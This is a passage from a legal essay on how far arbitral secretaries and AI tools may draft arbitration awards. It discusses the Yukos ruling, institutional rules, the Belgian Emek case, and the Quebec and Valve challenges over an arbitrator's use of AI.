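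Legal writers disagreed much more than this suggests. Vlas (2021), the Advocate General who advised the Dutch Supreme Court on the case, reviewed their opinions. Gary Born saw no blanket prohibition on secretaries drafting awards, provided the tribunal reviews the work carefully. Sanders thought the tribunal must give its reasons in its own words. Von Hombracht-Brinkman would allow a secretary to draft an award only if the tribunal has no lawyers on it. Her position makes sense if the purpose is to help lay arbitrators with legal prose, but it allows drafting in the same situation that went wrong in *Sacheri*, where the arbitrators could not assess what the lawyer had written.

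With opinion this divided, the court had good reason to find no settled rule. Many practitioners may well disapprove of assistants drafting awards, but that does not make an award voidable.

### A role that nobody explained to the parties

Russia also complained that the tribunal had never told it what Valasek was really doing. Assuming Russia's account of his introduction was right, the court accepted that the tribunal had failed to inform the parties fully about his work. But it held that the failure was not serious enough to annul the awards.

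This is the weakest part of the ruling when read with the rest. The court left drafting to the tribunal's discretion unless the parties had agreed otherwise. Rainey and Sharma likewise advise parties worried about secretaries to agree on the secretary's role in advance. But parties can only limit a role they know about, and Russia had little reason in 2005 to negotiate over drafting by a man introduced as a contact person. It could have asked what an assistant to the tribunal would do, and a more suspicious party might have. Even so, a tribunal that stays silent about an assistant's role keeps its full discretion and, at least on these facts, runs little risk of having its award set aside.

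### Five more years in court

Russia appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Vlas advised the judges to reject the complaint about Valasek, and on 5 November 2021 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) did so with abbreviated reasons. Dutch law allows this when a complaint raises no question that matters for the consistency or development of the law. The Court of Appeal's ruling on the assistant therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not explained in its own words what an assistant may write.

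The case continued for another four years over an unrelated issue. Russia claimed that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration, and the Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal had wrongly refused to consider this claim. It sent the claim to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled in February 2024 that Russia had raised it too late. The Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025 (Wilts, 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*). In March 2026 the English court rejected Russia's objections to enforcing the awards, except on the legal costs that the tribunal had awarded. The English court's summary of Russia's defence covers bribery, tax fraud, hidden documents and payments to a witness, but does not mention Valasek.

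### The presumption that the arbitrators checked

Nobody proved that Fortier, Poncet and Schwebel had checked Valasek's drafts. The court described checking as the arbitrators' job and treated the drafts as theirs once they had accepted them. Russia therefore had to show that something had gone wrong, but most of the evidence about checking was in the deliberations, which are secret. Rainey and Sharma, who approve of the ruling, concede that such facts may be "virtually impossible to expose".

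Putting the burden of proof on the challenger is defensible. Accusing arbitrators of neglecting their personal duty is serious, and Vlas thought that this, together with the restraint courts should show towards awards, justified the difficulty of proving it. If suspicion were enough, losing parties would ask for drafts and time sheets in every large case, and arbitrators would speak less freely to each other for fear that their discussions might later come out in court.

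The presumption was also plausible on the facts. Unlike the builders in *Sacheri*, all three arbitrators were eminent lawyers who could understand every line that Valasek gave them. Their own hours also support the presumption, although Russia relied on them for the opposite purpose. The arbitrators averaged 1,661 hours each in the merits phase, or about 41 full working weeks, and people who have worked on a file for that long are well placed to notice when a draft leaves something out. Russia also had not alleged blind copying, so the court was not dismissing such a claim.

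That last point is more doubtful than it looks, though. Russia had offered to call Valasek as a witness about his hours and his contribution to the decisions. The court refused, partly because it already assumed he had written the drafts, and partly because Russia had not sufficiently substantiated its claim that he took part in deciding. But Valasek was one of the few people who could have substantiated that claim. Vlas defended the refusal on the technical ground that interpreting Russia's offer of proof was a matter for the Court of Appeal.

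The secrecy of deliberations was applied more broadly than it needed to be. It protects what the arbitrators said to one another and how each of them leaned. A note that an assistant had spent, for example, 900 hours summarising evidence and 600 drafting the chapter on damages would reveal neither. Puertas and Álvarez, who otherwise think the decision sound, argue that secrecy is not a compelling reason to withhold a general description of an assistant's tasks. Such a note would not have settled who decided the case, but it would have given Russia something more specific to challenge than a total number of hours.

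Vlas limited the presumption. He wrote that arbitrators would breach their mandate by blindly adopting a secretary's text, and that their signatures do not by themselves prove that they carried out the mandate in person. The signatures therefore establish only who formally made the award. A court that followed Vlas would have to annul an award if a challenger showed that the arbitrators had signed a draft without examining it.

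### If the draft comes from software

Much of the Dutch courts' reasoning in the Yukos case applies to chatbots, although the courts were not considering them. Proof that a model had written 70% of an award would establish authorship, which the Court of Appeal thought insufficient to set aside the award. An arbitrator who had decided the case and used the model to put her reasons into prose would be in much the same position as one who had instructed Valasek to do so.

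One half of the court's threshold treated a breach as serious if the assistant had final responsibility for part of the award. That test is little help with AI, because software cannot take legal responsibility and the arbitrator always keeps it, however little she has done. A court would have to decide whether she had left a substantive decision to the model.

The answer depends heavily on what she asked for. In the oven dispute, she might tell the model to explain an award of €15,000 on the basis that the contract requires notice to arrive and the seller's email never did. Her instructions already contain the decision, so she can check the draft against it. If she instead uploads the file and asks for an award, the draft contains an outcome before she has chosen one, and the court's suggestion that the drafting may have followed the decision no longer applies. She could still reach her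 own decision after reading the file, but her signature would be weak evidence that she had.

A court also has much less reason to presume that an arbitrator checked a draft if AI wrote it. The three Yukos arbitrators averaged 1,661 hours in the merits phase, so it was reasonable to suppose that they knew the case well enough to review a draft. A sole arbitrator can get an AI draft without having spent any time on the file, so a court would need some other reason to believe that she knew the case. An arbitrator also ought to check more of a model's draft than of one by Valasek, because a model, unlike him, has no reputation to lose if it invents a source.

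The court's two words for the check, correctness and completeness, require different work. She can check much of the draft's correctness by looking up each citation and redoing the arithmetic. Completeness is harder to check. If the draft leaves out the fact that the bakery's mail server's log has no record of the seller's email, she will notice only if she has read the log herself.

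## What arbitral institutions let a secretary write

The Dutch court in the Yukos case let the tribunal decide how much a secretary could draft, partly because the applicable rules did not address the question. Many arbitral institutions now have rules or guidelines on secretaries. The best-known ones forbid a tribunal to delegate its decision, but they differ on which parts of an award a secretary may write and how much say the parties get.

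### Four texts compared

Article 44 of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026) allows a tribunal to appoint a secretary after consulting the parties, "without delegating its decision-making authority". Under a note to parties and tribunals that the ICC (2026) reissued on 1 June, the secretary may draft procedural orders and "factual portions of an award", such as the history of the proceedings, a chronology and a summary of each side's position. The tribunal must review those drafts itself. The secretary may also attend deliberations, do legal research and check citations and dates. Appleton is stricter than the ICC in wanting arbitrators to check every citation personally.

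Article 14A of the LCIA rules (2020), which covers secretaries, requires the parties to agree on the person, the tasks and any hourly rate before the secretary starts, and again before the secretary takes on anything extra. It does not list tasks. In *P v Q*, an LCIA case under earlier rules, the parties had accepted a secretary without limiting his tasks. Under the 2020 rules, they would have had to agree on what he could do. However, a party that does not object within a reasonable time set by the tribunal counts as having agreed, so a lawyer who leaves the tribunal's email unanswered may have consented to a secretary drafting the whole award.

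The Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre (HKIAC) issued guidelines in 2014 that parties can adopt and that apply by default when a member of HKIAC's staff serves as secretary. Wolters Kluwer cites them as an example of rules that confine a secretary to the non-substantive parts of an award. They also forbid a tribunal to rely on a secretary for "any essential duties of the tribunal", as quoted by Kluwer Arbitration Blog. The 2014 Young ICCA Guide, written by former secretaries and discussed in *P v Q*, is looser and lets a secretary draft "appropriate parts" of an award.

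| Text | What a secretary may draft | What say the parties have |
|---|---|---|
| ICC rules and note, 2026 | Factual parts of the award; lawyers dispute the rest | The tribunal must consult them |
| LCIA rules, 2020 | Whatever the parties agree | They must agree, but silence counts |
| HKIAC guidelines, 2014 | Non-substantive parts only | The tribunal must consider their comments |
| Young ICCA Guide, 2014 | "Appropriate parts", under the tribunal's direction | The guide is voluntary and imposes no duty |

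All four institutions let a secretary do more than scheduling and filing. None expressly allows a secretary to write a full draft, although parties could agree to that under the LCIA rules.

Article 44 of the ICC's 2026 rules requires only consultation with the parties about a tribunal secretary, and the LCIA treats the parties' silence as agreement. Pinsent Masons' *How the ICC’s 2026 rules formalise tribunal secretary role* overstates the parties' power by describing a veto at the ICC and a requirement of express agreement at the LCIA.

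Some other institutions are stricter. Wolters Kluwer's *The Australian Centre for International Commercial Arbitration’s Guideline* describes Australian guidelines from 2017 that require the parties' consent and limit a secretary to non-substantive drafting. Stockholm's guidelines from the same period mentioned only "organizational, clerical and administrative functions". In the 2015 survey of practitioners that Bermann used in the Yukos litigation, 68% of respondents thought the use of secretaries needed more regulation.

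The ICC also discourages delegation by making tribunals pay a secretary out of their own fees, whereas at the LCIA the secretary's fees are part of the costs of the arbitration. Having to pay would hardly deter an arbitrator from using a chatbot, because a subscription costs so little.

### The secretary in the Belgian case

The ICC's wording came before Belgium's highest civil court in a case that the Canadian law firm Singleton Reynolds calls *Emek v European Union*. A three-member ICC tribunal had appointed an associate from the chairman's law firm as secretary, with the parties' express consent. It then issued an interim award that decided one issue in the claimant's favour. The defendants asked whether the secretary had written the chairman's questions for the expert witnesses and how much of the award she had drafted.

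*Delegation of Tasks to Arbitral Secretaries* (Allemeersch and Buelens, 2021) summarises the chairman's fairly full answer. He said the secretary had prepared the questions, attended the deliberations and helped draft the award. He also said he had reviewed every sentence and footnote, and had corrected the draft where his own judgment or discussions with his colleagues required it. Dedezade, a lawyer at Howard Kennedy, describes this more bluntly as an admission that the secretary had drafted decision-making parts of the award.

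The defendants asked for a breakdown of her hours and copies of what she had written. The tribunal refused, so they petitioned the Brussels Court of First Instance to annul the award.

The court rejected the petition on 17 June 2021. It accepted that a secretary's legal research and drafting are intellectual work that could influence a decision, and looked for safeguards. The parties had seen this secretary's CV and accepted the ICC's note. She had taken ICC training for secretaries, including a session on drafting enforceable awards. She had attended the deliberations without joining the substantive discussion, and the arbitrators confirmed that each of them had contributed to the award. The transcripts did not support the defendants' allegation that the chairman had not seemed to know his own questions at the hearing.

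As in *P v Q*, most of the evidence came from the arbitrators themselves. The chairman's account was more specific than anything the Yukos tribunal told Russia, and the award stood despite his candour. But reading every sentence of a draft is a better way to check that what it says is correct than to notice what it leaves out.

The court also thought the secretary's youth made her less likely than an experienced secretary to sway the tribunal. That is plausible for a junior associate working for a senior lawyer. A chatbot has no seniority, but an arbitrator could easily defer to it because its answers seem to draw on more law than the arbitrator knows.

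### The argument over "and/or"

The legal question depended on two paragraphs of the ICC's 2019 note. Under paragraph 184, the tribunal must always review the file personally, whatever work a secretary does. Under paragraph 187, arbitrators who ask a secretary for notes or memoranda still have a duty "personally to review the file and/or to draft any decision".

The Brussels court reasoned that paragraph 184 already made personal review compulsory, and that if the ICC had also wanted to stop secretaries from drafting decisions, it would not have written "and/or" in paragraph 187. It concluded that the tribunal did not have to do the drafting itself. A secretary could write part or all of an award, as long as the tribunal reviewed the text and corrected it to match its own views.

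The Court of Cassation upheld this on 24 April 2023. It also reasoned that paragraph 187 lets a secretary prepare notes and memoranda, which may become the basis of an award or even part of it. Singleton Reynolds reads the decision as holding that having a secretary draft the award itself is not improper delegation. Kluwer Arbitration Blog describes a narrower holding, that the notes and memoranda may go into the award if the arbitrators personally review, correct and verify them.

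Singleton Reynolds finds the reading of "and/or" artificial, and a hypothetical lease shows why. One clause says that hiring a cleaner does not release the tenant from the duty "to report leaks and/or to pay rent", and another requires the tenant to report leaks in all circumstances. Nobody would conclude that the rent is optional. In a sentence about what does not release someone from their duties, "and" and "or" mean nearly the same thing, so the slash probably adds nothing. The original sentence also presupposes that the tribunal has a duty to draft.

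The firm has two other objections. First, the 2019 note's list of permitted tasks mentioned only the factual portions of an award, which would be strange if a secretary could write all of it. Second, the list let secretaries attend hearings and take minutes, and the note did not expressly require the arbitrators to attend, so by the court's logic an arbitrator could skip the hearing and read the minutes. The second objection is stronger because it shows how much the court's reading could excuse, while the list in the first may not be complete, since "such as" introduces the tasks.

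The argument from memoranda is better. If a secretary may write three pages on whether an undelivered email counts as notice, and the arbitrator checks them and agrees, there is no point in making the arbitrator reword them. But this argument only supports using the secretary's text on questions the arbitrator chose to ask. A secretary who writes the entire award also chooses which questions to discuss, and a tribunal that just corrects the draft may never consider the ones left out.

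The ICC has since rewritten the passage twice without settling the matter. In 2021 it merged the two paragraphs and dropped the separate statement that the tribunal must always review the file. The 2026 version, issued three years after the Court of Cassation's ruling, still contains "and/or". Its reference to the tribunal's duty to "draft itself" any decision sounds strict, but it also drops the older ban on relying on a secretary for an arbitrator's "essential duties", which sounds more relaxed.

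The Belgian reading fits the new text less well because no separate paragraph now makes review compulsory. If "and/or" were optional, a tribunal could choose which duty to keep and write an award without reading the file, which no court is likely to accept. A court that wanted the same result today would do better to rely on the argument from memoranda.

CEPANI, Belgium's arbitration centre, covers secretaries in guidelines that took effect the same day as the ICC's new note. According to Chambers' *The CEPANI 2026 Arbitration Rules*, a tribunal that appoints a secretary must still personally review the file, the procedural documents and the awards. This wording avoids the problem with "and/or". A duty to review an award also suggests that somebody else may have drafted it.

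### Whether writing is part of deciding

The quarrel about wording reflects a disagreement about what writing does for the person who decides. Constantine Partasides's warning about the choices hidden in a first draft, which came up in connection with *P v Q*, is from his 2002 article "The Fourth Arbitrator?" He concluded that "the act of writing is the ultimate safeguard of intellectual control" and that arbitrators should be reluctant to give it up.

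Ten years later, in a book chapter called "Secretaries to Arbitral Tribunal", he had softened his view. He now thought that writing is that safeguard for some people, but that others can keep "the same level of control" when someone else writes the first draft. He left it to the arbitrator to judge whether to delegate the draft. If she judges badly, he argued, the fault lies in appointing her, not in the use of secretaries. Dedezade quotes both passages.

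The later view reflects more realistically how differently people work, but it doesn't address the earlier warning. An arbitrator who loses control of the reasoning because the draft left something out won't know it, so she is badly placed to judge whether she needed to write the draft herself.

In defence of delegation, Allemeersch and Buelens note that clerks at the US Supreme Court and their counterparts at the European Court of Justice do work similar to a secretary's without much controversy. Singleton Reynolds observes that junior lawyers in North America routinely draft documents for which a senior lawyer takes responsibility. But much of what junior lawyers draft argues for a client, and the other side will attack it. Nobody outside the tribunal sees a draft award, except at the ICC, where the tribunal must submit it to the institution's review body, called the Court, before signing.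 The Court can require changes of form and draw attention to points of substance, but it must leave the decision to the tribunal.

In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Polkinghorne and Rosenberg report how people who want a narrow role for secretaries answer the comparison with judges. On this view, an arbitrator who lacks the time to write an award should not have accepted the case, because arbitrators, unlike judges, can decline a case when their diaries are full. A reader, Duarte Henriques, added sarcastically that parties might otherwise start appointing "Firms of Arbitrators". The argument is good against overbooked arbitrators, but less persuasive against one who has enough time and writes badly.

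Polkinghorne and Rosenberg wanted a uniform standard and listed fifteen questions it should address. One was whether a secretary may draft the substantive portions of an award, and they left it open. According to their survey of the rules, guidelines in Finland at the time barred secretaries from drafting awards at all.

A ban on substantive drafting, like Hong Kong's, depends on being able to tell the substantive parts from the rest. Wolters Kluwer's example of the operative part casts doubt on this, because a secretary can write that part without deciding it. A part that seems non-substantive can also contain a decision. In the oven dispute, a secretary might draft a chronology, which the ICC's note expressly permits, and include the entry "6 March: the seller notifies the bakery of the strike". Whether the seller did so is the main issue, and the arbitrator has to decide it. If she lets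 the entry stand, the background section will have settled that issue before she reaches the reasons. The entry should record only that the seller claims to have sent an email.

So the ban is a rough guide to where the danger lies, but an arbitrator can follow it without assessing her own ability to concentrate.

### Starting from a half-page note

A tribunal can also keep control by telling the drafter what it has decided before any drafting begins. In the oven dispute, the arbitrator has read the file, heard the bakery's owner and made up her mind. She gives her secretary half a page. The seller must pay €15,000, for three reasons:

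1. The strike clause requires notice to reach the buyer.
2. The owner was credible, and the mail-server log has no trace of the email.
3. The seller had to prove notice, and a copy in its own outbox does not prove delivery.

Under the ICC's note, the secretary can write the procedural history, the chronology and the summaries of the arguments. Whether he can also turn the arbitrator's three reasons into finished paragraphs depends on how one reads "and/or". The Belgian courts would let him if she has reviewed the file and corrects his draft. On the stricter reading, she has to write those paragraphs herself, which might take an afternoon in a dispute of this size. The ICC expects a tribunal that is unsure what a secretary may do to consult the ICC's secretariat.

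At the LCIA, what the secretary may write depends on what the parties agreed. If they accepted "drafting the award on the arbitrator's instructions", the secretary can write all of it. If they accepted only research and scheduling, the arbitrator has to ask them before he starts drafting, although she need not show them her note. Under the Hong Kong guidelines, the secretary would write only the background sections. The arbitrator would write the reasons and the one-line order to pay, although there is little point in her writing the order herself. Under the Young ICCA Guide, the secretary can probably draft the reasons, because the arbitrator has given him direction and will supervise the result, but the word "appropriate" leaves a good deal to her judgment.

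The note is useful whichever rules apply. To write it, the arbitrator has to commit to reasons, and she may find that one of them does not work. This preserves some of what Partasides valued in writing without requiring her to compose every page. A dated note would also be evidence that she made her decision before the draft was written. In the Yukos case, the Hague court could only treat that sequence as a possibility.

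The arbitrator can also compare the draft with her note. While explaining her first reason, the secretary notices that the contract requires the seller to "give" notice, which the seller argued does not mean delivering it. Her note doesn't address this, so he adds a possibly good argument of his own, that "give" must mean something more than dispatch because another clause uses "send" where the parties meant dispatch. By checking the draft against her note, she can spot this fourth reason, which she might otherwise take for part of her own reasoning, and go back to the contract to decide whether she accepts it.

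With three arbitrators, the secretary could learn the reasons by attending the deliberations instead. The ICC permits this, and in 2015 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court accepted that a secretary who is to draft an award may assist at that stage. Wolters Kluwer disagrees, arguing that only arbitrators should witness how the tribunal reaches its conclusions. A written note avoids this problem. The three arbitrators would also have to agree on its wording, and might find that they had agreed on €15,000 for incompatible reasons.

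Half a page is not always enough. If the secretary expands it into a forty-page award, most of the reasoning will have come from the secretary. The note should therefore cover every point on which the outcome depends, including the answer to the losing side's best argument. Even then, it can't cover an argument the arbitrator overlooked. A good secretary who sees that the arbitrator has missed the seller's point about "give" will raise it with her before writing that part of the award. A chatbot given the same half page may just supply its own answer, so she would have to ask it to list any arguments that her note does not address, and then check that list against the parties' submissions.

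## Two awards challenged because an arbitrator used AI

On 22 April 2026 a Quebec Superior Court judge in Montreal annulled an award because none of the legal authorities the arbitrator relied on existed (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*, 2026 QCCS 1360). It is the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. In December 2025 a federal court in California had dismissed a similar challenge by a customer of the games company Valve, without deciding whether AI had written the award. In both cases the losing side had to infer the use of AI, mostly from the text of the award.

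### A notice sent almost three years after the refusal

The Quebec case arose from two agreements that the Centre de Santé Osman, a private residence for adults that works for the public health system, signed with a Montreal health authority in August 2019. According to Osman's association, ARIHQ, the first resident arrived 23 months later, and Osman received nothing for the places it had kept available. The claim was for an estimated 1,225,000 Canadian dollars.

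Under a national agreement, residences pursuing such claims had to send a written notice of disagreement within 90 days, unless the authority and the association agreed in writing to extend the deadline. The authority gave its last refusal on 3 November 2021, and the association sent its notice on 1 August 2024. Santé Québec, which had by then absorbed the authority, asked the sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss the claim as late. He heard the parties for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later, without considering whether Osman deserved the money.

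The dates were clear enough, so the dispute was mainly about whether the clause was valid. Quebec's Civil Code does not let parties change the statutory limitation period, which is three years for a claim like this. Osman and the association said the 90-day clause changed it. Jeanniot held that the clause was valid because it set a condition for bringing a claim and did not change the limitation period.

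They applied to annul the award in early November, days before the three-month deadline. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected their first argument, that the award conflicted with public policy. In Quebec, as under the Model Law, an arbitrator's legal error is not a ground for annulment, even if the law is mandatory. Sheehan added that the Court of Appeal had enforced a 120-day notice clause in a construction contract in 2012, despite the same objection. Jeanniot's result was therefore possible under Quebec law.

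### From choosing an arbitrator to a ban on delegation

The other argument was that Jeanniot had delegated part of his decision to generative AI. (The applicants had also claimed that he denied them a hearing, but they dropped this in court.) Santé Québec pointed out that the statutory list of grounds does not include the use of AI. Sheehan agreed, but the list does include a serious breach of the procedure the parties chose, and he held that an arbitrator can commit such a breach while deliberating. He explained in paragraphs 73 to 87 why delegating the decision is one.

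He began from the premise that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to decide the case. Here the parties still chose their arbitrator, though only from a list of ten names.

Sheehan then turned to the value of writing reasons, citing a case in which Quebec's Court of Appeal had annulled an award that lacked the reasons the parties had agreed on. The court remarked that anyone who judges knows how often the attempt to justify a first impression shows it to be wrong. Sheehan also quoted the Supreme Court of Canada, which thought that writing reasons can in itself produce a better decision. Arbitrators such as Pierre Lalive had long said the same about their own work, but here the point became part of the legal case for annulling an award.

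Sheehan's other main argument concerned the secrecy of deliberations. The Court of Appeal had held in 2010 that arbitrators must not discuss a case with third parties once they begin considering their decision, so that an award reflects "the opinion of the arbitrators alone".

He concluded from all this, and from the need to keep public confidence in arbitration, that the chosen arbitrator must write the decision without delegating it to third parties (paragraph 86). Paragraph 87 allows researchers, clerks, translators, consultation with colleagues and the use of counsel's notes, provided the decision-maker stays responsible for the writing. Read without paragraph 87, paragraph 86 is stricter than the Dutch ruling in the Yukos case, which let an assistant draft.

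The arguments support different rules. The argument from the parties' choice supports a duty to decide in person, but has little bearing on who types the paragraphs. The argument about first impressions goes further and supports a duty to write, at least for people who think by writing. The secrecy argument, taken literally, would exclude even the clerks whom paragraph 87 permits. They all support a requirement that the arbitrator control the reasons. That is close to the Dutch position, except that Sheehan was much more willing to infer that an arbitrator had lost control.

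### Why a good justification from someone else is not enough

On AI, Sheehan quoted *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) by the American law professor Richard Re. Re observes that people usually treat a judicial decision without reasons as tentative, even if a party or an outside commentator could justify it. To Re, it matters partly that the deciding court itself "has adduced an acceptable justification", so judges who leave this to others have not done their job.

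Re's argument applies directly to this case, although Sheehan did not spell this out. The 2012 decision on the construction contract was a real authority for enforcing a notice clause. If any available justification were enough, Sheehan could have substituted that decision for the invented authorities in Jeanniot's award and let the award stand. On Re's argument he could not, because Jeanniot owed the parties a justification of his own.

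Re was writing about courts, so the argument must be narrowed to fit arbitration. An award normally stands even if its reasons are poor, so a challenger can demand only that the reasons be the arbitrator's own, not that they be acceptable. The quoted passage also leaves unclear whether a person who checks a draft and adopts it has "adduced" the reasons in it. The judges in the Yukos case thought so, and every judge who signs a clerk's draft presumably agrees.

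Sheehan also cited guidelines from the Canadian Judicial Council and said they clearly forbid judges to delegate the writing of a decision to AI. The passage he quoted forbids judges to delegate their decision-making power to an assistant or a computer program, but it does not mention writing. The difference would matter to a judge who decides a case and then has a chatbot write the ruling.

### Five footnotes

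Jeanniot had supported his legal analysis with five footnotes. The first cited a 2016 article on time limits by Frédéric Bachand, whose name was missing its final letter in the text of the award. Nobody could find the article. The next three cited two Court of Appeal decisions and one Superior Court decision that did not exist, and their reference numbers belonged to unrelated cases. The last cited an arbitration at a hospital as an example of an arbitrator accepting a 30-day limit in a contract, but Quebec's legal information service confirmed that there was no such award. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit set by statute.

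Santé Québec argued that the court should not find that Jeanniot had used AI, or even that the authorities were missing, without an expert witness. Sheehan needed only to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities, and anyone could look up the reference numbers. Santé Québec also relied on immigration cases in which the Federal Court had tolerated officials' use of a program called Chinook. Sheehan replied that the evidence in those cases showed an official had made the decision. Chinook displays information from the file and does not use AI to decide anything.

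The five sources were the only authorities Jeanniot used to support his own reasoning, since every other case in the award appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments. Sheehan's central finding, based on this, was that Jeanniot's authority "had been delegated" and that he had abdicated his role of reviewing the result (paragraphs 113 to 116), so the award had to be set aside.

### What Jeanniot says he did

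According to Mayer Brown's summary, Jeanniot gave a different account to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review. He said he drafted the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and only then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted he had not checked the authorities, because he trusted the service. Both annulment applications named Jeanniot as a third party, but Sheehan's judgment contains no explanation from him.

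Some of the award fits this account. The 90-day clause and the dates support dismissal without any case law, and several paragraphs argue, without citations, from freedom of contract and the need for predictable dealings between institutions. Paragraphs 71 and 88 are harder to explain. The first quotes the missing article, and the second describes what the Court of Appeal supposedly held about a collective agreement. Someone who finishes an argument and then looks for references doesn't usually have a quotation ready. So the tool probably wrote some of the legal discussion as well as the footnotes, on the one point that the parties seriously disputed.

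That still does not show that the tool chose the outcome. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that the failure of all the authorities persuaded the court that Jeanniot had gone beyond using AI as an aid and delegated the decision. But the share of false citations measures how well an arbitrator checked, and is a poor guide to who decided. An arbitrator who reaches a decision alone, then asks a tool for five authorities and checks none of them, could end up with five false ones, while one who lets a model decide the whole case and then checks every citation will have none.

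This evidence proves that Jeanniot failed to verify the tool's output, but it shows only that he may have delegated the decision. Of the seven acts of deciding, he may have done most of the first five himself and skipped the sixth. Sheehan's second finding, that Jeanniot did not review what the tool produced, should therefore carry more weight than the first. It is hard to doubt, and Jeanniot has since admitted it. The first finding would have been stronger with evidence of what he asked the tool and when.

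### Whether the difference matters

The difference matters for the annulment because legal errors do not justify annulment, and misremembering a case, or even five, is a legal error. Sheehan needed a finding of delegation to treat the bad citations as a breach of the parties' procedure. If Jeanniot's account is true, the award looks more like one with very bad legal research, which a court would normally have to let stand.

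But looking up an authority can change the decision it supports. If Jeanniot had searched for the three court decisions and found nothing, he would have had to ask whether Quebec law supported him at all. Real research would have led him to material that weakened his position. Another arbitrator had reached the opposite result on the same question, and Sheehan himself rejected Jeanniot's description of the 90-day limit as a forfeiture clause. In paragraph 120, Sheehan likewise wrote that a party could reasonably think a proper check would have made Jeanniot reconsider.

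Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* treats the case mainly as one about verification. On that reading, Jeanniot's failure to check the authorities compromised his reasoning process, and if he had confirmed them, his use of AI would not by itself have invalidated the award. That is probably the safest lesson for arbitrators to take from the judgment, but it is incomplete as a statement of the law because it would also clear an arbitrator who let a model choose the winner and then checked its citations.

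The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guidance, written before the judgment, is stricter. It advises a tribunal not to delegate legal research to AI if the research could influence a decision. According to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, this reflects Sheehan's main concern. Research that cannot change a decision adds nothing of substance to it, and readers of an award assume that the cases in it helped to persuade the arbitrator. Both points would count against Jeanniot if he answered that his search was not meant to influence anything.

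A challenger could also make the simpler complaint that the parties never had a chance to comment on the five authorities. Mayer Brown suggests that in England, a tribunal may breach its duty of fairness if it uses invented authorities in its reasoning without letting the parties address them. The challenger would not have to prove who had decided the case, or even that AI was involved. Jeanniot could have taken an easy precaution by emailing the parties his list and asking for comments. One of their lawyers would probably have found the problem quickly.

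### One false citation among eleven

Sheehan limited the ruling in paragraph 117, where he wrote that not every award that contains wrong references or was drafted with AI help should have the same outcome. A court first asks whether there was a significant breach of procedure. It then weighs the nature of the breach, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how much it affected the award.

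Suppose that Jeanniot had cited ten real cases that supported him and an eleventh that did not exist. The eleventh would show that he had failed to check one reference, but it would be weak evidence that he had handed over the decision, since the other ten suggest that somebody had done real research. If the false case only repeated a point that three of the real ones had established, removing it would change nothing, and the award should survive.

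But the ten real cases might all concern undisputed points, such as the general freedom to make contracts, while the false one is the only support for enforcing the 90-day clause. The proportion of false citations is the same, but the decision now depends on the false one, so a court could reasonably find that a check might have changed the result. Counting citations is therefore a poor test, and a court has to work out what each one supported.

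The test is hard to apply if all eleven cases are real but a log shows that the model chose the outcome. That would seriously damage a procedure based on choosing a particular person, yet it may not have changed the award if Jeanniot would have reached the same result himself. Sheehan's judgment doesn't resolve this, because he found that the breach was serious and had also probably affected the outcome.

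Even that last finding was generous to the applicants. Jeanniot could have cited the 2012 decision on the construction contract as genuine authority for much the same result, so a proper search might only have replaced five bad footnotes with one good one. The reasons would certainly have been different, but it is much less certain that Osman would have won.

Courts elsewhere might require more than a breach. According to Gleiss Lutz's *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co*, German law requires that the breach presumably affected the award. English law requires substantial injustice, as *P v Q* showed. Wolters Kluwer notes that the drafters of the Model Law left courts free to annul an award for any procedural defect, however minor, but that courts generally look for a serious one. In paragraph 119, Sheehan also left open what should happen on an appeal or judicial review, where a court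 can examine the ruling itself and might let a correct or reasonable decision stand despite the breach.

A trial court issued the judgment, and no appeal has come to light. The judgment did not award Osman any money. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, and that person will have to consider the same 90-day clause and late notice.

### The game buyer and the arbitrator's holiday

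John LaPaglia bought games through Steam, Valve's online shop, and claimed that Valve's breaches of competition law had made him pay too much. He estimated his loss at $3,266.72. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers and rejected all of them in January 2025. LaPaglia then asked a federal court to cancel the award (LaPaglia, 2025, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*). He objected to the joint hearing and the exclusion of an expert report, and said that Saydah had outsourced his role to AI.

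Some of his evidence was about the circumstances in which Saydah issued the award. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The last written arguments arrived on 23 December, and Saydah issued a 29-page award 15 days later, on the day he was due to leave for the Galapagos. During a break, Saydah had told the parties that he used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club.

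The rest came from the award. Saydah wrote, without citing a source, that the gaming platform Roblox had innovated with "more mature content like horror elements paying off". LaPaglia said this was untrue because Roblox was a children's game with no horror in it, and that nobody had mentioned the subject at the hearing. He made the same complaint about sentences on Chinese competition and on a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, which Saydah dated to "just last year".

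The first sentence may well be true, because Roblox hosts games that its users make, and horror games are popular there. The one about Sony is odder, because the two companies announced their partnership in 2019, more than five years before the award. A model or a person could make that mistake by repeating an old article. If LaPaglia described the record correctly, the sentences suggest that Saydah took facts from outside the evidence. That would be a fair complaint whether or not he got them from ChatGPT.

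LaPaglia's lawyers then had a law clerk ask ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph. ChatGPT answered that the paragraph's awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralisation suggested AI. This is very weak evidence. The clerk did not know how often ChatGPT's guesses are wrong and had no sample of Saydah's own writing to compare. Linguists in the Yukos case did compare writing samples, but even they could not persuade the Dutch court that authorship showed who had decided. Incoherence and awkward phrasing are at least as typical of a tired person hurrying to catch a plane.

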